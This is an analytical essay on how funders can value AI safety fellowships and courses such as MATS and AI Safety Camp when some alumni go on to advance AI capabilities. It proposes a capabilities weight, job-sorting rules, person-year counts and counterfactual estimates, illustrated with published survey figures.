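# How to count AI safety program alumni who go on to advance AI capabilities

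## What field-building valuations count, and what they leave out

AI safety field-building increases the number, skill or influence of people working on AI safety through programs such as fellowships, courses, university student groups and workshops. Some funders call it capacity-building. An alumnus is anyone who completed one of these programs. Many alumni go into safety work, whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Others go into capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring powerful systems sooner. Many people in the field think capabilities work raises the risk that these programs exist to reduce.

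An impact analysis by MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, listed three alumni working on capabilities. One of them gave their job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic." Anthropic is a frontier AI company, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which gives a model most of its general ability. A funder who paid for that fellowship place has to decide how to count the outcome. It could be a success, because someone who understands the risks now works on an important team. It could count as zero, because the money produced no lasting safety researcher. Or it could be a loss, because the fellowship helped a talented person build stronger models faster.

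Program organizers know about this problem. In 2023, MATS reviewed criticisms of programs like its own, including that they encourage talented people who end up furthering capabilities. It called the concerns real and important.

A valuation can avoid the decision by starting from a pipeline count, which uses a tally of program outcomes, such as alumni placed in safety jobs, as a proxy for impact. The pretraining job adds one to a tally of jobs at AI organizations and nothing to a tally of safety researchers, but no alumnus can lower either total.

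### Why funders count researchers

In principle, a funder could skip the counting and estimate how much each program lowers existential risk, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point of probability). This would put a student reading group and a lobbying campaign on the same scale. But the funder would need to know how much a year of research, or a new researcher, changes the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody has good data on that.

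So evaluators measure something one step earlier that they think leads to lower risk. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and runs training programs, did this when it commissioned a set of cost-effectiveness models in 2023. It chose this approach because an evaluator can find out how many people a program reached and what they now research, and can do so in time to change the program.

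An intermediate unit leaves out anything it doesn't measure. CAIS ranked as its top limitation that its unit covers only researchers, which implicitly gives the labor of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders no value. That omits a benefit, but harm done by alumni can be left out for the same reason. As a partial fix, CAIS suggested setting a fixed exchange rate between its unit and other goods. The same fix works for harms, and the capabilities weight defined below is such an exchange rate.

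### The quality-adjusted research year

The unit in the CAIS models is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of research labor (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning research community, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The work must take place now, at the researcher's peak productivity, and the researcher must remain in the AI profession. The models scale real research years up or down to account for differences from this standard.

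Three weights do most of the scaling, and each is a rate at which the evaluator would trade one hour of labor for another.

- **Scientist-equivalence** compares types of researcher. A research scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1.
- **Ability** compares researchers of the same type, with 1 as the average. The models put undergraduates on one summer course at about 0.9 and PhD students in a strong university group at about 1.5.
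- **Relevance** compares topics, with adversarial robustness at 1. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model, counts as 10.

To get from these weights to a career, the models add up a product over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

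The time discount reduces the value of research by 20% for each year it is delayed. At that rate, one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now. CAIS defended the figure by pointing to how research fields grow, since a person who joins a field of three can steer it in a way that a person who joins a field of 300 cannot. It acknowledged that others might prefer later research because researchers would have access to more advanced models.

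The benefit of a program is then a difference:

benefit = expected QARYs with the program − expected QARYs without it

Cost-effectiveness is the number of QARYs a program adds divided by its cost in millions of dollars. The write-up for student programs starts with a toy case in which a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60, so the expected contribution is 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs per student. Without the program, they would all work on topics with a relevance of 0 and produce no QARYs. The program therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

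These are some results for real programs and for a hypothetical baseline, in which a funder pays an unusually able scientist to study trojans for a year.

| Program (2023 estimates) | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLSS, a discontinued summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
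| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |

The estimates are now out of date, and they were uncertain even when they were new. Most of the inputs were first-pass guesses by CAIS staff and outside practitioners. To estimate relevance, the modelers asked people who knew each program which topics participants worked on before and after it, then used CAIS's own judgment of each topic's relevance. They acknowledged that this method was not robust enough for such an important input, and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. Plausible disagreements about relevance alone could change a result by a factor of about 1,000.

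The workshop's high score also comes from an effect that would be very hard to observe. The models assume that the workshop made professional researchers' interests slightly more relevant, by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 on the relevance scale, and multiply that shift across many people and many years. If shifts too small to show up in anyone's job title can do that much good, similar shifts could also do harm, and a count of jobs would miss both the good and the harm.

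### Where a capabilities career goes

An alumnus who works on pretraining is employed full time, has stayed in the AI profession, and may be very able, so most of the terms in the product are well above zero. The exception is relevance. Its lowest value in the worked examples from CAIS is 0, which is given to topics of limited relevance to AI safety. None of the other terms can be negative, so on those values no alumnus can score below 0, and one who trains frontier models scores the same as one who leaves AI for an unrelated career.

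A program's total can still be negative, but only because its benefit is the "with" figure minus the "without" figure. Suppose a fellow would have done safety research anyway, but the program's contacts led them to a pretraining job instead. The "without" figure is then larger, and the lost research years count against the program. The loss doesn't include any harm from the stronger models the fellow goes on to build.

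If the toy program also gave each of its ten undergraduates an extra 2% chance of an equally long career in capabilities research, it would add 11.6 expected years of capabilities research alongside its 11.6 QARYs. Its score would stay at 58 per $1 million, but someone who thinks a year of capabilities research does as much harm as a QARY does good would value the program at zero.

If an evaluator thinks capabilities research is harmful, counting it as zero can also make a program's score too low. Some of the researchers at a conference like NeurIPS work on making AI systems more capable. When a workshop moves one of them into safety research, the calculation includes the value of the safety research but not the benefit of avoiding the capabilities research they would have done. The evaluator should count both.

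The definition of relevance allows negative values. Relevance is a rate of exchange, so a person who would give up an hour of safety research to prevent an hour of pretraining work is assigning pretraining work a negative relevance. CAIS published a spreadsheet that documents its parameters, with a separate tab for the most contentious and hard-to-define ones, and encouraged people with other views to propose their own quantitative models. An evaluator could try entering −5 as the relevance of capabilities work and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

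That would give odd answers, though, because the other weights describe safety research. The model counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, so it would also treat a capabilities engineer as a tenth as harmful as a capabilities scientist, even though training frontier models takes a great deal of engineering. The 20% discount is also a poor fit, because it is justified by the idea that early researchers can shape a small, young field, and capabilities research is neither small nor young. It seems cleaner to leave the QARY as a measure of safety research and give capabilities careers a separate term.

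### The price of a new researcher

A simpler kind of valuation estimates the cost of producing one safety researcher. In January 2024 Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, published one for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment for $10,000. Yagudin is an alumnus of the camp, as disclosed in the assessment.

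The main evidence is career histories. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had attended three of the camps and found 21 who had no publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project. They then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 who had plausibly turned towards AI safety after attending. A separate survey got replies from 24 people, about a tenth of all participants, and 4 of them said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate among all participants would be 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin's final estimate was 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

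The organizers had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. With about 100 participants, that works out to between $6,000 (most optimistic) and $60,000 (most pessimistic) per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. The camp looks cheap on those numbers, since a year of training on a grant from a nonprofit fund cost about $53,000 and supporting a working researcher for a year cost about $80,000.

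This calculation leaves out capabilities careers because of assumptions the authors state near the start. They assume that more AI safety research is good, and note that this may be false if the research also increases AI risk. They also assume that the camp has no negative effects on its participants or on the field. Setting these effects to zero is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a $10,000 study. But it provides no evidence that the effects are small, so the assessment is a poor basis for telling a funder that the harm is negligible.

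The method could record a capabilities career as a success. The 21 people in the wider group had publications relating to AI or AI safety, so a paper on training larger models would qualify someone for it. This mistake is less likely in the narrower group of 8, because the authors chose those people for a turn towards safety. The assessment also repeats the organizers' list of positions that participants went on to hold, which names employers such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic but doesn't describe the work. Holton and Yagudin declined to grade the research, partly because it is often unclear how much a piece of work contributes to safety and how much to capabilities.

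One calculation in the discussion beneath the assessment combines the two kinds of valuation. At a cost of $30,000 per researcher and ten QARYs from each, it gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. The figure falls to about 75 with the 20% discount and the assumption that half of the new researchers become scientists and the rest contribute nothing. A three-year delay before they start would halve it again. These corrections all adjust how much good an alumnus does, and the lowest value an alumnus can receive is zero.

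### A weight for capabilities careers

To let an alumnus count below zero, the valuation needs one more number. The capabilities weight, w, is the number of safety careers whose benefit is cancelled by one added capabilities career. The net value of a program, measured in safety careers, is then:

net value = added safety careers − w × added capabilities careers

As in the QARY formula, "added" means the number with the program minus the number without it. The situation without the program is the counterfactual. Either difference can be negative, so a workshop gets credit for drawing people out of capabilities work whenever w is positive.

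If w is zero, the formula counts only added safety careers, as both valuations above in effect do. A positive w means capabilities careers do harm, and a negative w means they do good on balance. When w is positive, 1/w is the net-neutral ratio, the number of added capabilities careers that one added safety career offsets. If w is 0.1, for example, one safety career offsets ten capabilities careers.

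Suppose AI Safety Camp spends $300,000 and produces ten new safety researchers, at $30,000 each. Suppose also, purely for the arithmetic, that it adds two capabilities careers, each of which cancels out w safety careers. If w is 0.1, the net value is 9.8 safety careers and the cost per career barely changes. If w is 1, the net value is 8, at $37,500 each. If w is 5, the net value is zero, and the camp isn't worth running at any budget. This break-even weight equals the added safety careers divided by the added capabilities careers. Leaving capabilities careers out of the valuation is harmless if the true weight is far below break-even, but can reverse the verdict if the true weight is near it.

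The funder's three possible answers about the pretraining alumnus correspond to a negative, a zero and a positive w. But w matters only if the program led the alumnus to join the pretraining team. If the alumnus would have joined the same team without the fellowship, the program added no capabilities careers, and the entry is zero whatever the value of w.

The formula counts every career of a given kind equally. An evaluator with better data can replace the number of safety careers with QARYs, but w must then be the number of QARYs that one capabilities career cancels. A weight estimated in one unit can't be used with the other.

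An evaluator who wants to use the formula has to find:

- how many alumni do safety work and how many do capabilities work, with a stated rule for doubtful jobs (one of the three people whom MATS listed under capabilities was working on "AI safety-boosting startups");
- how many of each would have ended up in the same kind of work without the program;
- whether an added capabilities career does harm, does good or makes no difference, which fixes the sign of w;
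- how large the effect is compared with that of a safety career, which fixes its size;
- what to do about alumni who found AI companies, since one founder can create jobs for hundreds of other people;
- how long the careers on each side last and how good the work is, if a headcount is too crude;
- what the program cost.

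## Sorting and counting alumni jobs

An evaluator can't tell from an employer's name whether an alumnus does safety or capabilities work, because frontier AI companies hire for both. Job titles don't help much either. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they were about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that could belong to someone on almost any team there. They were going to do safety work with Evan Hubinger's team on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior.

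So the count has to start with the work alumni do each day. Most jobs are easy to classify once the evaluator knows this. The others are hard because safety work is defined by a job's main purpose and capabilities work by its main effect, so a job can meet both definitions.

### A sorting procedure

The evaluator can take each alumnus through the same steps:

1. Find out what the person spent most of the past year working on. A team name is a start, but a paper, a talk or a two-line email from the alumnus is better.
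2. Ask who uses the results, and for what.
3. Ask whether the employer would want the work done even if it cared only about selling a stronger product.
4. If the answers agree, put the job in the safety or the capabilities column. If they conflict, put it in a mixed column and write down why.
5. If nobody can find out what the person does, record "unknown" and leave it there.

| Job | Starting column | Evidence that settles it |
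|---|---|---|
| Safety team at a frontier company | Safety | Papers or project descriptions about finding or reducing a risk |
| Pretraining, model design, faster training | Capabilities | Team membership is usually enough |
| Post-training | Mixed | Whether the person's projects aim at safer behavior or at higher scores and sales |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | Mixed | Whether the results inform release decisions or give training teams a target |
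| Training environments | Mixed | Whether developers use them to teach skills or to catch misbehavior |
| Work outside AI | Neither | A current job description |
| Studying, job-hunting, retraining | Not yet placed | A second look a year later |

The three mixed rows cover work that can serve safety, capabilities or both. Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable product, and the same team may teach the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and also to write better code. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. People who check whether their company's model could help someone make a biological weapon are doing safety work if the result can delay the release. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. A difficult coding benchmark can become a target for every company's training team, even if its designers didn't intend that.

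Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practices and earns rewards for succeeding. Mechanize, a company founded by former staff of the research group Epoch AI, builds them for AI companies to train their models on. A safety researcher might build a nearly identical environment to see whether a model cheats. Someone counting jobs can't tell from the code whether to classify the builder's work as capabilities or safety, but might be able to tell from who the customer is.

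These judgments can change the count a lot. Suppose that in an invented group of 100 alumni, 72 clearly do safety work, 4 clearly do capabilities work, 12 have mixed jobs, and 12 work outside AI or haven't found a job yet.

| Mixed jobs counted as | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 84 | 4 | 21 to 1 |
| Half of each | 78 | 10 | About 8 to 1 |
| Capabilities | 72 | 16 | 4.5 to 1 |

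The capabilities share rises from 4% to 16% across these rows, although the alumni hold the same jobs in each. An evaluator who publishes only one row makes a large decision for readers. Publishing the mixed column separately takes one more line and lets readers count those jobs in whichever category they choose.

Splitting a mixed job in half works when the person divides their time, say with two days a week on pretraining and three on safety. It works less well when the same work has both effects. A researcher whose safety method also makes models more useful may be doing a full safety job that also advances capabilities, rather than half a job of each kind. That person should then be counted as one safety career and some fraction of a capabilities career. With a capabilities weight of 0.1, someone counted fully as both has a net value of 0.9 safety careers, while someone split in half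 has a net value of 0.45.

### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People are shown two answers from a model and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI in 2017. He saw it as a first step towards getting AI systems to do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula.

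The method also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released late that year.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, has argued that a large part of RLHF research's impact was commercial. The method helped turn language models into products people would pay for, and ChatGPT's success then drew in money and competitors that sped up the whole industry. If Habryka is right, an alumnus who improved RLHF in those years should be counted at least partly as having advanced capabilities, even if their motives were sincere.

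Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay, arguing that RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' income because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable, and that holding it back would have led people to underestimate their models for longer, with a more abrupt jump when somebody did use it. He also thought the research was useful for alignment, because the simplest approach is the natural one to test first and more ambitious approaches build on it.

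Two of these arguments are easy to confuse when sorting jobs. The first is that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. If so, RLHF researchers added less acceleration than they seem to have, but their work is no less a contribution to capabilities. The second is that RLHF did little for products, which does affect how their jobs should be sorted. Christiano expected that to change, and it did, as AI companies made training on feedback a standard part of building a model.

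He also warned against treating all progress in RLHF as progress in alignment, which is a decent rule for sorting jobs. Studying how human feedback fails when people can't judge a model's answers counts as safety work, while running routine preference training so that customers like the next release better counts as capabilities work, even though alumni in either job would put RLHF on their résumés.

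A commenter in a 2026 online discussion of field-building made a more radical version of the charge. The commenter distinguished alignment methods that work "locally", on today's models in their current situations, from methods that would keep working however capable models became. If a local method makes a model reliable enough to sell and build on but can't be extended to much stronger models, its main effect could be that developers reach those stronger models sooner, without a method that works on them. The commenter would therefore count some alignment researchers among the people going into capabilities, and thought that most of MATS was too focused on local problems. The commenter no longer believes the most extreme version of this argument, but knows people who do.

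The size of this correction depends on how many safety researchers it reclassifies. If a count starts with 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities, moving 20 from safety to capabilities lowers the ratio from 8:1 to 2:1. Moving 35 makes the two groups equal.

The correction would be hard to apply person by person, though. An evaluator would have to predict which of today's methods will still work on future models, but researchers in the field disagree about that, and job descriptions can't resolve the disagreement. It seems better to count these researchers under safety, since that is their main purpose, and to show separately how the program's value would change if a quarter or half of them were counted under capabilities.

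Others would skip the columns and score each piece of research as its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes. If X is below 9, research that produces ten units of safety progress and one unit of acceleration scores higher than research that produces one unit of safety progress and no acceleration. This is the net value formula applied to research instead of careers. It would suit a program with a dozen alumni and an evaluator willing to read their papers, but nobody is likely to read all the papers by several hundred alumni.

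### What MATS has reported

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programs, and its figures for capabilities work range from about 1% to about 10%.

MATS's lowest figure for alumni working on capabilities comes from its 2024 analysis, which covered its first four programs, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS surveyed the alumni in early to mid 2024, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) counted as working on capabilities.

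MATS first gave that last figure as 7%, which fits five people out of 72. It then published an erratum that removed four of the five. Two hadn't finished the program before winter 2023–24, so they were outside the scope of the analysis. The other two hadn't filled in the survey until September 2024, after MATS had frozen the data. MATS still listed those two and the one remaining person "for full transparency", and noted that counting the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. It considered that figure misleading because it left out several other alumni who had also replied late.

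Under the sorting procedure, the first of the three jobs, on Anthropic's pretraining team, is capabilities work. MATS listed another as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which counts as mixed until someone finds out how the person divides their time. The third person was working on safety startups at an incubator for defensive technology, which would probably count as safety work if the startups fit that description. So the strict count is one in 74 and the loosest is three in 74. Nobody outside MATS can tell which of the three jobs the 1.4% figure refers to.

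A slightly earlier figure is that 3.7% of surveyed alumni said they were working on capabilities. It comes from a reply on MATS's behalf in the discussion beneath the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), though people often attribute it to the retrospective itself. The reply doesn't include the number of respondents, so 3.7% could mean two people out of 54 or three out of 81.

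The highest figure, about 10% of alumni in capabilities roles, is inferred from two sources. In the same 2026 discussion that produced the argument about local alignment, a commenter wrote that "longitudinal MATS career data" showed alumni in safety and capabilities roles at a ratio of 8 to 1. The commenter's phrase "our alumni" suggests that they work at MATS. When recruiting for its summer 2026 program, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and another of its announcements specified that this meant people who had graduated before 2025. The 10% estimate comes from dividing that 80% by 8.

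The 10% estimate assumes that the two figures cover the same people. The ratio may describe only alumni with employers, which would exclude independent researchers. In the 2024 survey, excluding them would have left 49% in safety jobs, and an 8 to 1 ratio would have meant about 6% in capabilities.

The 2024 survey gives a ratio of about 56 alumni in safety to 1 in capabilities. The 3.7% figure gives about 21 to 1, if 78% were in safety then too, and the 2026 comment gives 8 to 1. If MATS had caused every one of these jobs, its net value would be positive under the first ratio as long as one capabilities job did less harm than 56 safety jobs did good. Under the last ratio, the threshold would be 8 safety jobs.

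### Why the figures differ

Nonresponse could explain part of the gap. The 72 people who responded were 46% of those surveyed, which implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 didn't answer. If s is the share of those 85 who do capabilities work, the share among all alumni is (1 + 85s) / 157.

| Share among the 85 who didn't answer | Share among all 157 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
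| 17% | About 10% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 55% |

Only the limits in the first and last rows are certain from the survey alone, and they are too far apart to be much use. The middle rows are more informative. If one in ten of the alumni who didn't respond did capabilities work, the true share would be about 6%, over four times the published share. For the overall share to reach 10%, about 17% of nonrespondents would have to do capabilities work, 12 times the rate among respondents.

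It is hard to tell whether that is plausible. Someone who has joined a pretraining team might well ignore a survey from the safety program that trained them, but people who have left AI altogether also have little reason to reply, and they would lower the share. The only direct hint comes from the late replies, because people who answer a survey late often resemble those who never answer. At least two of the late repliers selected capabilities work, and MATS says only that "several" others replied late. If there were eight others, the capabilities share among late repliers was 20%. That figure is a guess based on a handful of people, but it suggests that alumni who never replied differ from those who answered on time.

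Job changes are the next possible explanation. The 2024 survey reached the most recent alumni less than a year after their program ended, and they have had two more years to change jobs since. There were reasons to expect that some would. According to a comment on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, that winter's fellows were most interested in working at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Mentors rated 15% of the fellows 5 out of 10 or lower on commitment to reducing AI risk, where a 5 meant that the fellow might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. MATS also acknowledged the concern that well-meaning young researchers could drift from their values after joining a frontier company.

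One commenter objected that many of the mentors work at those companies and so are poorly placed to judge. MATS answered that these mentors had given slightly lower ratings than the others, averaging 7.3 against 8.0. MATS thought the difference was probably due to both stricter marking and less committed fellows.

The safety share barely changed between the two dates, at 78% and then about 80%, which limits this explanation. If both figures used the same categories, the growth in capabilities work must have come from the fifth of alumni who were doing neither in 2024, such as students who have since graduated and taken jobs, rather than from a net loss of safety researchers. A list of who moved where would make this easy to check, but MATS hasn't published one.

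The third possibility is that MATS sorted the jobs differently. In 2024 alumni chose their own categories, and MATS said in the comments that people on safety teams at frontier companies generally chose alignment or control, and some also chose capabilities. Someone with a mixed job at a company they joined for safety reasons will probably choose a safety category. MATS also said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the 8 to 1 ratio comes from that research, somebody at MATS classified the jobs, probably from public profiles, and may have put post-training and other mixed jobs under capabilities.

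In the invented group of 100 above, that change alone can turn 21 to 1 into 8 to 1 with only 12 mixed jobs, counted as half of each. So all three explanations could be true at once, and the published figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

The 10% figure seems a better starting point than 4% for valuing MATS. It is more recent, it probably covers many of the people who ignored the survey, and whoever gave it had no obvious reason to make the program look worse. But it comes from one sentence in a comment, with no job list or sorting rule behind it, so the evaluator should also repeat the calculation with 4% and check whether the conclusion changes.

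*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website that names no publisher, draws on application records and a third-quarter 2025 survey of 123 alumni. The survey has no capabilities category, and its columns for "AI safety org" and "frontier lab" overlap heavily. Of the 18 respondents in the latest cohort, 94% are in the first column and 100% are in the second. The site's page on MATS alumni puts the share at AI safety organizations at 50–80% or more, although every cohort in its own table is at 83% or higher. The site also includes a warning that the respondents are unusually engaged and successful. Until MATS confirms that the data are its own and explains the columns, an evaluator should leave the site's numbers out of the count and ask MATS for the survey.

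### Counting years instead of people

A survey taken soon after a program ends may be too early to show where alumni will end up working. In December 2024, MATS looked at fellows from the extension of one of its 2024 programs, within five months of its end. 61% were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. But 33% were doing independent research, which often depends on short grants, 22% were studying for a PhD, and 17% hadn't found employment. Most had wanted to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded.

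A count taken in December 2024 would have found very little capabilities work. Some of those people have probably since got the jobs they wanted, and a fellow whose grant runs out may take whichever well-paid job comes first. So although the early count is accurate for that month, it isn't a good estimate of what these people will do with their careers, which is what a funder is paying for.

Person-years are a better unit. The evaluator adds up the years alumni have spent in each column, so someone with one year in safety and four in capabilities adds one to the safety total and four to the capabilities total. Suppose a program has 100 alumni. In the first year, 80 do safety work and 2 do capabilities work, and every year after that, 4 move from safety to capabilities.

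| | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot in year 1 | 80 | 2 | 40 to 1 |
| Snapshot in year 5 | 64 | 18 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Total person-years, years 1–5 | 360 | 50 | 7.2 to 1 |

The first snapshot makes the program look far better than its five-year record, and the last makes it look worse. Counting person-years is also fairer for alumni who move from capabilities to safety, because it includes their time in each. The reply that gave the 3.7% figure mentioned an alumnus who had joined a capabilities team at a frontier company and switched to safety projects as soon as they could. A snapshot would count that person under capabilities or safety, depending on the month.

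Snapshots are also a problem when a program is growing, because recent graduates make up a large part of its alumni and have had the least time to change jobs. MATS avoids most of this problem by limiting its 80% figure to people who graduated before 2025, but this leaves out its newest and largest cohorts. An evaluator counting person-years can address the same problem by grouping alumni by graduation year and comparing the groups the same number of years after the program, such as two and five.

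Evaluators can follow people for this long without relying on surveys. Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of AI Safety Camp participants without needing a reply from any of them. A larger program could limit the work by checking public profiles once a year, emailing only the people whose team or task is unclear, and having two people sort the doubtful jobs separately. The evaluator should write the sorting rule before looking at any jobs, because they may be tempted to count a friend's post-training job as safety work. The final count should also include the number of people nobody could trace.

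### What other programs publish

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot Impact (which runs courses on AI safety) and ARENA (which trains research engineers). Only two published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. None had specified its outcome measures before a cohort started. Some gave different figures for the same outcome in different places, which Thomas-Walters attributed to outdated numbers.

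None of the placement rates that Thomas-Walters quotes for other programs comes with a capabilities share:

- BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or giving the number of graduates behind the percentage.
- LASR Labs, a research program in London, reports that 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The figure appears only in recruitment posts.
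- The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe, reports 70%, or 58 out of 83 alumni, in a donation appeal.

ARENA publishes reports on its programs, and Thomas-Walters found that ARENA and MATS gave more modest figures than the others and discussed their limitations. But the audit includes no ARENA figure for alumni in capabilities work, so an evaluator can't use it to compare ARENA with MATS on that measure.

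If a program sorted its jobs well, its safety placement rate puts a ceiling on the share of alumni doing capabilities work. At Talos, 25 of the 83 alumni are outside the 70% counted as safety placements, so the ceiling is 30%. The true share is probably much lower, since people who train for policy careers rarely end up training models. At LASR Labs the ceiling is 10%, but its alumni are technical researchers whom frontier companies would like to hire, and the ceiling would be higher if a few mixed jobs were counted as safety. BlueDot's ceiling is 75%, assuming that no "impactful role" involves capabilities work.

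In the comments under the audit, ML4Good, which runs short training camps, said the audit had prompted it to publish its own impact assessment, which gives a response rate and tries to extrapolate to the alumni who didn't answer. By early 2024, Chris Clay had collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, which Thomas-Walters calls the largest alumni dataset in the field. Someone could sort those profiles by type of work and trace what each person has done since. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups and programs, is also building Talent Commons, a database that lets programs share information about participants who consent. It would be much more useful for counting alumni who advance capabilities if it recorded each person's employer, team and main task, with the date of every change.

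## Estimating what the program changed

Suppose a program has 80 alumni in safety work and 10 in capabilities work, and an evaluator sets the capabilities weight, w, at 1. Some alumni in each group would have done the same kind of work without the program, so the evaluator can't subtract 10 from 80 and credit the program with 70 safety careers.

Subtracting the raw totals can overstate the program's value, understate it or get its sign wrong. If eight of ten alumni work in safety and two in capabilities, and w is still 1, subtraction gives 6 regardless of what they would have done without the program.

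| What the ten would have done | Added safety careers | Added capabilities careers | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 safety, 3 capabilities | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 9 safety, 1 capabilities | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 safety, 8 capabilities | 6 | −6 | 12 |

### Paths with and without the program

Each alumnus has two paths, the one they took and the one they would have taken without the program. This table gives the effect of each combination on the program's net value, measured in safety careers.

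| Without the program | Safety with it | Capabilities with it | Other work with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | 0 | −1 − w: loses a safety career and adds a capabilities career | −1: loses a safety career |
| **Capabilities** | 1 + w: adds a safety career and avoids a capabilities career | 0 | +w: avoids a capabilities career |
| **Other work** | +1: adds a safety career | −w: adds a capabilities career | 0 |

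If w is positive, the program gets credit for diverting someone from capabilities to safety both because it adds a safety career and because it removes a capabilities career. At a w of 0.5, that person counts as 1.5 safety careers, while a former accountant who takes up safety work counts as 1. Someone diverted from safety to capabilities counts as −1.5.

The zeros are correct only if the program changed nothing about a career except its type, which is often not the case. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 10% of respondents said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Someone who starts safety work a year early adds a year of safety work even if they would have started eventually, just as someone who joins a pretraining team a year early adds a year of capabilities work.

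Nobody can observe what an alumnus would have done without the program, so the evaluator has to estimate probabilities. An alumnus now working in safety might have had a 50% chance of doing safety work anyway, a 20% chance of capabilities work and a 30% chance of something else. If safety work counts as 1, capabilities work as −w and anything else as 0, that person adds 0.5 + 0.2w to the program's estimated effect. An alumnus with the same probabilities who joined a pretraining team subtracts 0.5 + 0.8w.

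Some organizations ask alumni for these odds. In the notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, described a New Zealand policy adviser who had moved to a security studies degree at Georgetown. He estimated a less than 50% chance that he would have been on that path without the advice.

The net value formula needs only four totals: the number of safety careers and capabilities careers with the program, and the same two numbers without it. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to place every alumnus in a cell. A good comparison group can supply the last two totals even if nobody knows whose careers the program changed.

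### What participants would have done

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, argued in 2023 that most of its scholars (as it then called its fellows) would have ended up in AI or machine learning anyway. The typical scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors generally picked people already involved in AI. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants demanding questions about AI safety, which should have put off people who just wanted a way into the industry.

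This is a reasonable defense against the charge that MATS brings new people into AI, but a weaker one against the charge that it adds to capabilities work, because "AI or machine learning" covers a wide range of jobs. Kidd wrote that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation." If a scholar was headed for a job like that and a mentor's reference got them onto a pretraining team instead, the program made things worse by Kidd's standard, even though the scholar never changed fields.

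The argument also lowers the estimate of the program's benefit. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety channels, so many of the people it selected would probably have looked for safety work anyway. An evaluator who discounts the capabilities alumni because of their earlier plans has to discount the safety alumni for the same reason.

At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, Rocket and colleagues asked the scholars what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS hadn't existed.

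| Most likely alternative that winter | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

If each scholar picked one answer, 37% said they would have been doing alignment research anyway, but the write-up is inconsistent about whether they could pick several. The 21% who said they would have been at technology companies isn't an estimate of capabilities work, since some of the scholars who explained their answers described ordinary software jobs. One scholar said they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab, but doubted this was realistic and named an alignment internship as the alternative.

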